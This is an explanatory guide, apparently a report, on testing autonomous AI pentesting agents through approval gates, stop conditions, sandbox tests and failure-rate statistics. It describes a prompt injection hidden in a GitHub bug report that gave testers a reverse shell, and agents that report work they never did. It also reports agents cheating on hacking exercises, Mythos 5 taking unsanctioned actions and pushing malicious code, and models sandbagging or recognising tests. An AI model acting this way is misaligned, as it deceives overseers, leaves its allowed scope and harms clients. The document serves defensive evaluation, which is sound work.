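Most of the evidence comes from outside the agent because agents can report work they never did. In *Before trusting AI security agents, test and govern them*, Ruiz describes a study of "hallucinated compliance", in which an agent makes up a result instead of carrying out or refusing a request. A log entry could therefore read "task completed" whether or not the agent did the work.

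### The supervisor and the approval step

The test plan names a supervisor and a deputy, either of whom can stop a run without asking anyone. The supervisor does no other work while the agent is running. Under the Cloud Security Alliance standard, the target's owner must also be able to stop a run.

Approval works best when requests are rare and clear. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a guide to part of OWASP's standard, suggests levels of approval that the firm applies to the shop like this:

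| Risk | Example in the shop | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fetch a product page | None, inside a scope that the network enforces |
| Medium | Log in with a password found during the test | One approver, within 15 minutes |
| High | Change another customer's order | A more senior approver, within 30 minutes |
| Critical | Run an attack that could delete data or stop the shop | A senior approver, with an operator confirming live |

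If nobody answers an approval request in time, the action doesn't run, so requests aren't approved automatically while the supervisor is away.

The harness can't always classify an action by level. OWASP warns that a list of permitted actions doesn't restrict a model that has a tool for running arbitrary commands, and most pentesting agents have such a tool. The firm therefore puts the gate at the proxy, which holds any request that uses a newly found password or a method meant for changing data. Some requests that look like searches also change data, so the firm saves a copy of the shop before every run.

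The approval screen shows the exact request, the owner of the system it will reach, whether anyone can undo it, and the text that prompted the agent to propose it. It shows that text in raw form, since an attacker can hide instructions from a person reading the formatted version. Approval covers only that request, so the agent has to ask again if it changes even one character.

An agent can also cause serious harm through a series of steps that may each seem acceptable. For example, reading a settings page, using a password from it and opening the administrator's menu together let the agent delete the shop's catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance requires that, before the first step runs, the approval level match the worst action the series can lead to.

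The supervisor needs testing too. The firm mixes ten requests that should be refused into a day's ordinary ones and counts how many the supervisor approves. This can reveal a supervisor who approves everything, but ten requests are too few to measure a small error rate. The ARTEMIS study had no such check.

### Stop conditions and a timed shutdown

The firm agrees before the test that it will end an agent run when any of these things happens:

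- a canary raises an alert
- the agent tries to reach a forbidden address, even if the proxy blocks it
- the worker crashes, which may be a sign of an attempted escape
- the shop fails five health checks in a row, or more than 10% of its responses are errors for a full minute
- the supervisor loses sight of the logs

The limits for the shop's health are OWASP's suggested starting values. The last condition is there so that the agent doesn't keep working unsupervised if contact is lost. OWASP also recommends a watchdog on separate infrastructure that sends an alert after five minutes without contact. The Cloud Security Alliance is stricter and requires the agent to suspend its attacks until supervision returns.

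A timer on another machine shuts the worker down after four hours, whatever the orchestrator is doing. Neither the agent nor the orchestrator can change the timer, and extending it requires a second person's approval.

The firm tests the stop button before relying on it. In the example, the orchestrator stops planning within two seconds, but a port scan it had already started keeps contacting new machines for another 40 seconds because the button doesn't stop the worker's background jobs. The firm changes the button to cut the worker's network connection first and then close the container.

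This is why the Cloud Security Alliance wants evaluators to test every stop channel, from the person who gives the order to the place where it takes effect. It also requires that queued and delegated work be cancelled where possible. It is better to discover a delay like the one at OpenAI on 19 July during a drill than during an incident.

After each stop, the firm lists every account, session and key the agent created and records who removed it.

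### A human in the worker's place

For the human test, the firm switches off the model and gives a tester a command shell in the worker's container. The tester has only the worker's files, permissions and network access. The test follows the first of Pasquini and Bazyli's design rules, which is to assume that an attacker has already taken over the worker.

The tester tries each action on the forbidden list and records the outcome, then repeats the relevant ones from the model's side by typing the tool requests that the model would normally generate. These two positions test different controls. The attack on RedAmon showed that a check on the model's proposals does not stop an intruder in the worker.

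The human test avoids a common mistake that OWASP lists: treating an agent's refusal to attempt a forbidden action as evidence that the sandbox works. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* likewise distinguishes behavioural controls, which make an action unlikely, from structural ones, which prevent it. The test can't fully establish that a structural control prevents an action, because a better attacker with more time may find a way through.

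Mathematical proof can cover more attempts than any tester. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the AI as a source of any action that the software's format allows, and prove that the containment layer enforces its policy for all of them. As with the human test, the result doesn't depend on how well the AI behaves. But the proof covers only the events and actions in its mathematical model. It wouldn't reveal a kernel flaw that the mathematical model leaves out, or show that a developer had connected the real container to the wrong network.

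The human test doesn't need percentages, because a filter that lets a forbidden connection through once will probably do so again. A single forbidden connection that gets through therefore counts as a failure of the boundary. The tester still repeats the list after a restart and with several workers running, because settings may differ in those states.

In the example, the boundaries block 21 of the 24 forbidden actions on the list. A DNS lookup reaches the firm's outside server, a marked file in the download folder survives a reset, and the orchestrator's status page shows the names of other clients without requiring a password. The firm fixes all three and reruns the entire list, in case one repair has broken something else. It switches the model on only after all 24 attempts fail.

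### Two tests of proprietary agents in 2025

In 2025, IBM researchers had human testers run penetration tests on two real products to find out whether proprietary agents, which go through stricter reviews, have the same weaknesses as open-source ones (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Both products ran code and read text from outsiders, as many security copilots do, though neither was a security tool.

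One was an assistant that reads a bug report on GitHub and proposes a fix when a developer tags the report. The testers found that anyone allowed to open a report could hide instructions in it and, once a developer tagged it, run commands on the assistant's server. They opened a reverse shell from its container, which could reach cloud storage holding copies of other customers' code.

Several controls should have prevented this. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, which its developers based on commands used in benchmark tests. But some familiar utilities on the list have little-known features that start other programs. The software also skipped its list of banned commands whenever a command matched the approved list.

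The developers treated the tag as the user's consent to anything the agent did. The testers hid their instructions in a link with no visible text, so the person adding the tag saw an ordinary bug report while the assistant read the raw version. Existing monitoring missed the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed. An attacker could practise in a private project until an injection worked, then use it on the real target.

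The other product let customers build their own chatbots and give them tools. When the testers asked for code that would open a reverse shell, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging page ran customers' code without involving the model, so counting the model's refusals would not have revealed that route. Inside the container, the testers found no limit on outgoing connections, and they found internal service addresses and data left over from earlier sessions.

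Eykholt and colleagues had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure. This made the test faster, though they believe a determined attacker could have worked out the same things from outside.

The paper also doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made, so it doesn't show how often the assistant followed a hidden instruction. It doesn't describe any trial in which real developers looked for the hidden text, or any timed test of a stop button. The researchers reported the flaws but don't describe testing the repairs. They examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to judge whether agents had since become safer. Its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default in February 2026, but that doesn't show whether the two products had become safer.

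### Running the real agent

The firm runs the agent in the same lab with every boundary switched on. Before it starts, it writes down the number of runs, what counts as a failure and how it will combine the results. The Cloud Security Alliance standard requires this and forbids reporting only the best run. If the firm stops counting whenever the results look good, they will overstate the tool's performance.

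The firm plans 300 runs, six on each of 50 versions of the shop. Twenty versions are ordinary. Another 20 contain hostile material, such as hidden instructions, a file like those in the agent-phishing study, or a link to an excluded system. The last ten have no flaw the agent can exploit, because impossible tasks have led agents to go out of scope before.

An attempt to reach a decoy counts as a failure of the agent even if the proxy blocks it. In one test that Ruiz describes, an agent tried to contact a cloud service that hands out credentials, and only the controlled environment stopped it. Counting only successful attacks would have made that agent look safe. The firm also counts how many planted flaws the agent finds in each run, because an agent could stay in scope by doing nothing.

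A test can only count the failures that somebody notices. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models, each run 475 times on hacking exercises, tried to break the rules in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. Looking up answers online counted as cheating, so these aren't rates of attacks on outsiders.

AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating, improved it several times and checked it against examples people had identified. AISI still calls the figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. Questioning the models was even less reliable, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

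Proxy logs and canaries have an advantage here because they record a connection without interpreting it. For subtler failures, such as made-up findings, the firm also has a person read 30 transcripts chosen at random, including ones the monitor passed.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

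p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 60 clean runs less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates the bound.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate does this well |
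|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A tool with a 1% chance of failure per run has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A firm that scans 200 sites a year should therefore expect a failure, and needs boundaries that keep the damage small.

Small tests can miss even frequent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who tried five independent runs would see no unsanctioned actions 31% of the time.

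A vendor's assurance also needs a run count before it can serve as evidence. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the company's offensive agents have escaped their sandboxes. To put an upper bound on the escape rate, a customer would need to know how many runs that claim covers and how hard the agents tried to escape.

In the example, no agent touches a canary in 300 runs, but one tries to contact the stand-in for the payment company and the proxy blocks it. One such attempt in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of attempts. The firm shouldn't apply that figure to every kind of client, because only 60 of the runs used a shop with no exploitable flaw, and 60 runs without an attempt can't support a bound below 4.9%.

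An imperfect monitor weakens the result further. If the monitor catches only 80% of a certain kind of failure, 300 runs with none detected give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of that failure, instead of 1%.

### Why runs are often not independent

The formula is valid only if runs are independent, which they rarely are. Runs on the same shop share its pages and traps, so an agent that handles one run correctly will probably handle the next correctly too. If the shop alone determined the outcome, 30 clean runs on each of ten shops would amount to ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

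A rough correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per shop and r is the correlation between two runs on the same shop. If r is 0.1, ten shops with 30 runs each are equivalent to about 77 independent runs. Fifty shops with six runs each are equivalent to 200, which is why the firm built so many versions. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate r from the results, so the formula is only a planning guide.

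Agents can also influence one another, as they did in the AISI and OpenAI tests, so the firm wipes the worker, the memory and every shared store between runs, and restores the shop from its saved copy.

The lab also differs from the real world in that a malicious site owner doesn't pick attacks at random. After finding one that works, the owner can use it on every agent that visits. More runs can't fix this, because the upper bound applies only to the conditions the firm sampled, and a new attack is outside them.

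### A model that suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That is weaker than being sure, and a penetration test may look less like an evaluation, but the figure still makes it unsafe to assume that a model can't recognise a test lab.

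A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of suspicion inside Mythos 5.2. They linked suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

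A model that suspects a test may be more careful in the lab than with a client. Or it may assume that nothing is real and take more risks, as Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package. It could even hide its abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned a model might deliberately do badly on a test to avoid closer monitoring.

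According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but the two disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they're being tested. A pentest firm can't tell which explanation is right from clean transcripts.

Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested won't reveal much about whether the agent recognized the test. Ryan (2026) cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations about 80% of the time but mentioned this only about 2% of the time. OWASP has added an optional practice that Ryan proposed, called *Sandbagging Detection and Behavioral Consistency Validation*.

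Ryan's practice compares the same version of an agent under test conditions and in ordinary work. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly calls for labelled runs, in which the agent can detect that it is being evaluated, and blinded runs, which look like normal jobs. Evaluators compare how well the agent keeps to its scope, how much it covers and how often it makes up findings. A material difference between the two kinds of run limits the rating the product can receive.

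The firm does three labelled and three blinded runs on each version of the shop. The blinded shops have realistic order histories, and nothing in them is named "decoy" or "test". The instructions for both kinds of run include the permitted scope and contain no false claims about the network.

With 150 runs of each kind, the firm can detect only a fairly large difference. If there were five failures, all in the blinded runs, chance alone would produce that split about 3% of the time. Two or three failures wouldn't show much. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the model behaves the same outside tests, because it may have recognised both kinds of run as tests. The firm therefore keeps counting failures during its first client engagements, with the supervisor watching. The human test avoids the recognition problem because the model was switched off.

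### What the new standards require

Two organisations have published standards specifically for autonomous penetration testing, and both are still unfinished.

OWASP's early draft divides its requirements into three tiers. The lowest has 72 requirements and is meant to ensure that a platform stays in scope, stops immediately when told to and keeps an audit trail. It requires human decisions before irreversible actions and an action allowlist that the model can't change.

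The sandbox belongs to the second tier and containment tests for the more autonomous platforms belong to the third, which is an odd order. OWASP's own guide calls the filter on outgoing traffic the most "load-bearing" part of the sandbox requirement, but its suggested timetable lets firms build the sandbox during their first three engagements. The cases at OpenAI and Irregular are good reasons to have the sandbox working before the first engagement. A client should therefore ask specifically about the sandbox and the containment tests, even if a vendor meets the lowest tier.

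The Cloud Security Alliance standard is mainly about whether clients and auditors can rely on an agent's results. Someone other than the agent has to reproduce a finding before it counts as confirmed, except when repeating the attack would be unsafe or impossible. In that case, an evaluator can accept carefully preserved evidence from the original attack. Agreement between several of the product's own agents doesn't count as independent confirmation. A report with no findings must state what the agent tested and what it left out.

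The standard expressly doesn't certify that an agent is safe or contained. Vendors can follow it now, but nobody can issue a certificate under it until the alliance publishes three companion documents, including the guide for evaluators. None of the three existed when the standard came out.

Vendors helped write both standards. Astra Security's *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026) describes the company as a co-leader of OWASP's project, and the four people credited with the alliance's document all work for Terra Security. These vendors know the products well, but clients should still ask for results from someone with no stake in the sale.

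### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. Under the Cloud Security Alliance standard, a claim lapses after a material change to the model, its instructions, the orchestrator's decision-making, the tools or the saved memory, even if the agent made the change itself. OWASP's second tier requires vendors to retest their safety controls after updates.

The agent framework, or harness, can matter as much as the model. In a study that Ruiz summarises, agents built on the same five models refused or blocked 52.3% of malicious requests in one framework and 30.8% in another. The models are old, but a vendor who replaces the framework still changes the product, even if the model stays the same.

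| Change | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|
| New container settings, host, proxy or network route | The human test |
| New model, instructions or memory | The agent runs |
| New tool or new orchestrator | Both |
| New type of client, such as an internal network | Both, in a lab that resembles the client's systems |
| Newly published way to escape the sandbox | The affected checks in the human test, after patching |
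| A canary alert, or an attempt to leave the scope during client work | Both, once the firm knows the cause |

The firm also repeats the human test every three months, since settings can change without notice. If the vendor hosts the model and can replace it unannounced, the firm asks for a fixed version and runs a short daily check. Twenty clean runs still leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, so the daily check can catch a serious change but not a subtle one.

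Six weeks into the example, the vendor offers a new model that finds more of the planted flaws. The human test still passes because the boundaries haven't changed. But in 300 new runs, the agent tries to contact the payment company nine times, compared with once before. If both versions were equally likely to do this, an increase this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The proxy blocks every attempt, but the firm keeps the older model for client work until the vendor can explain the difference.
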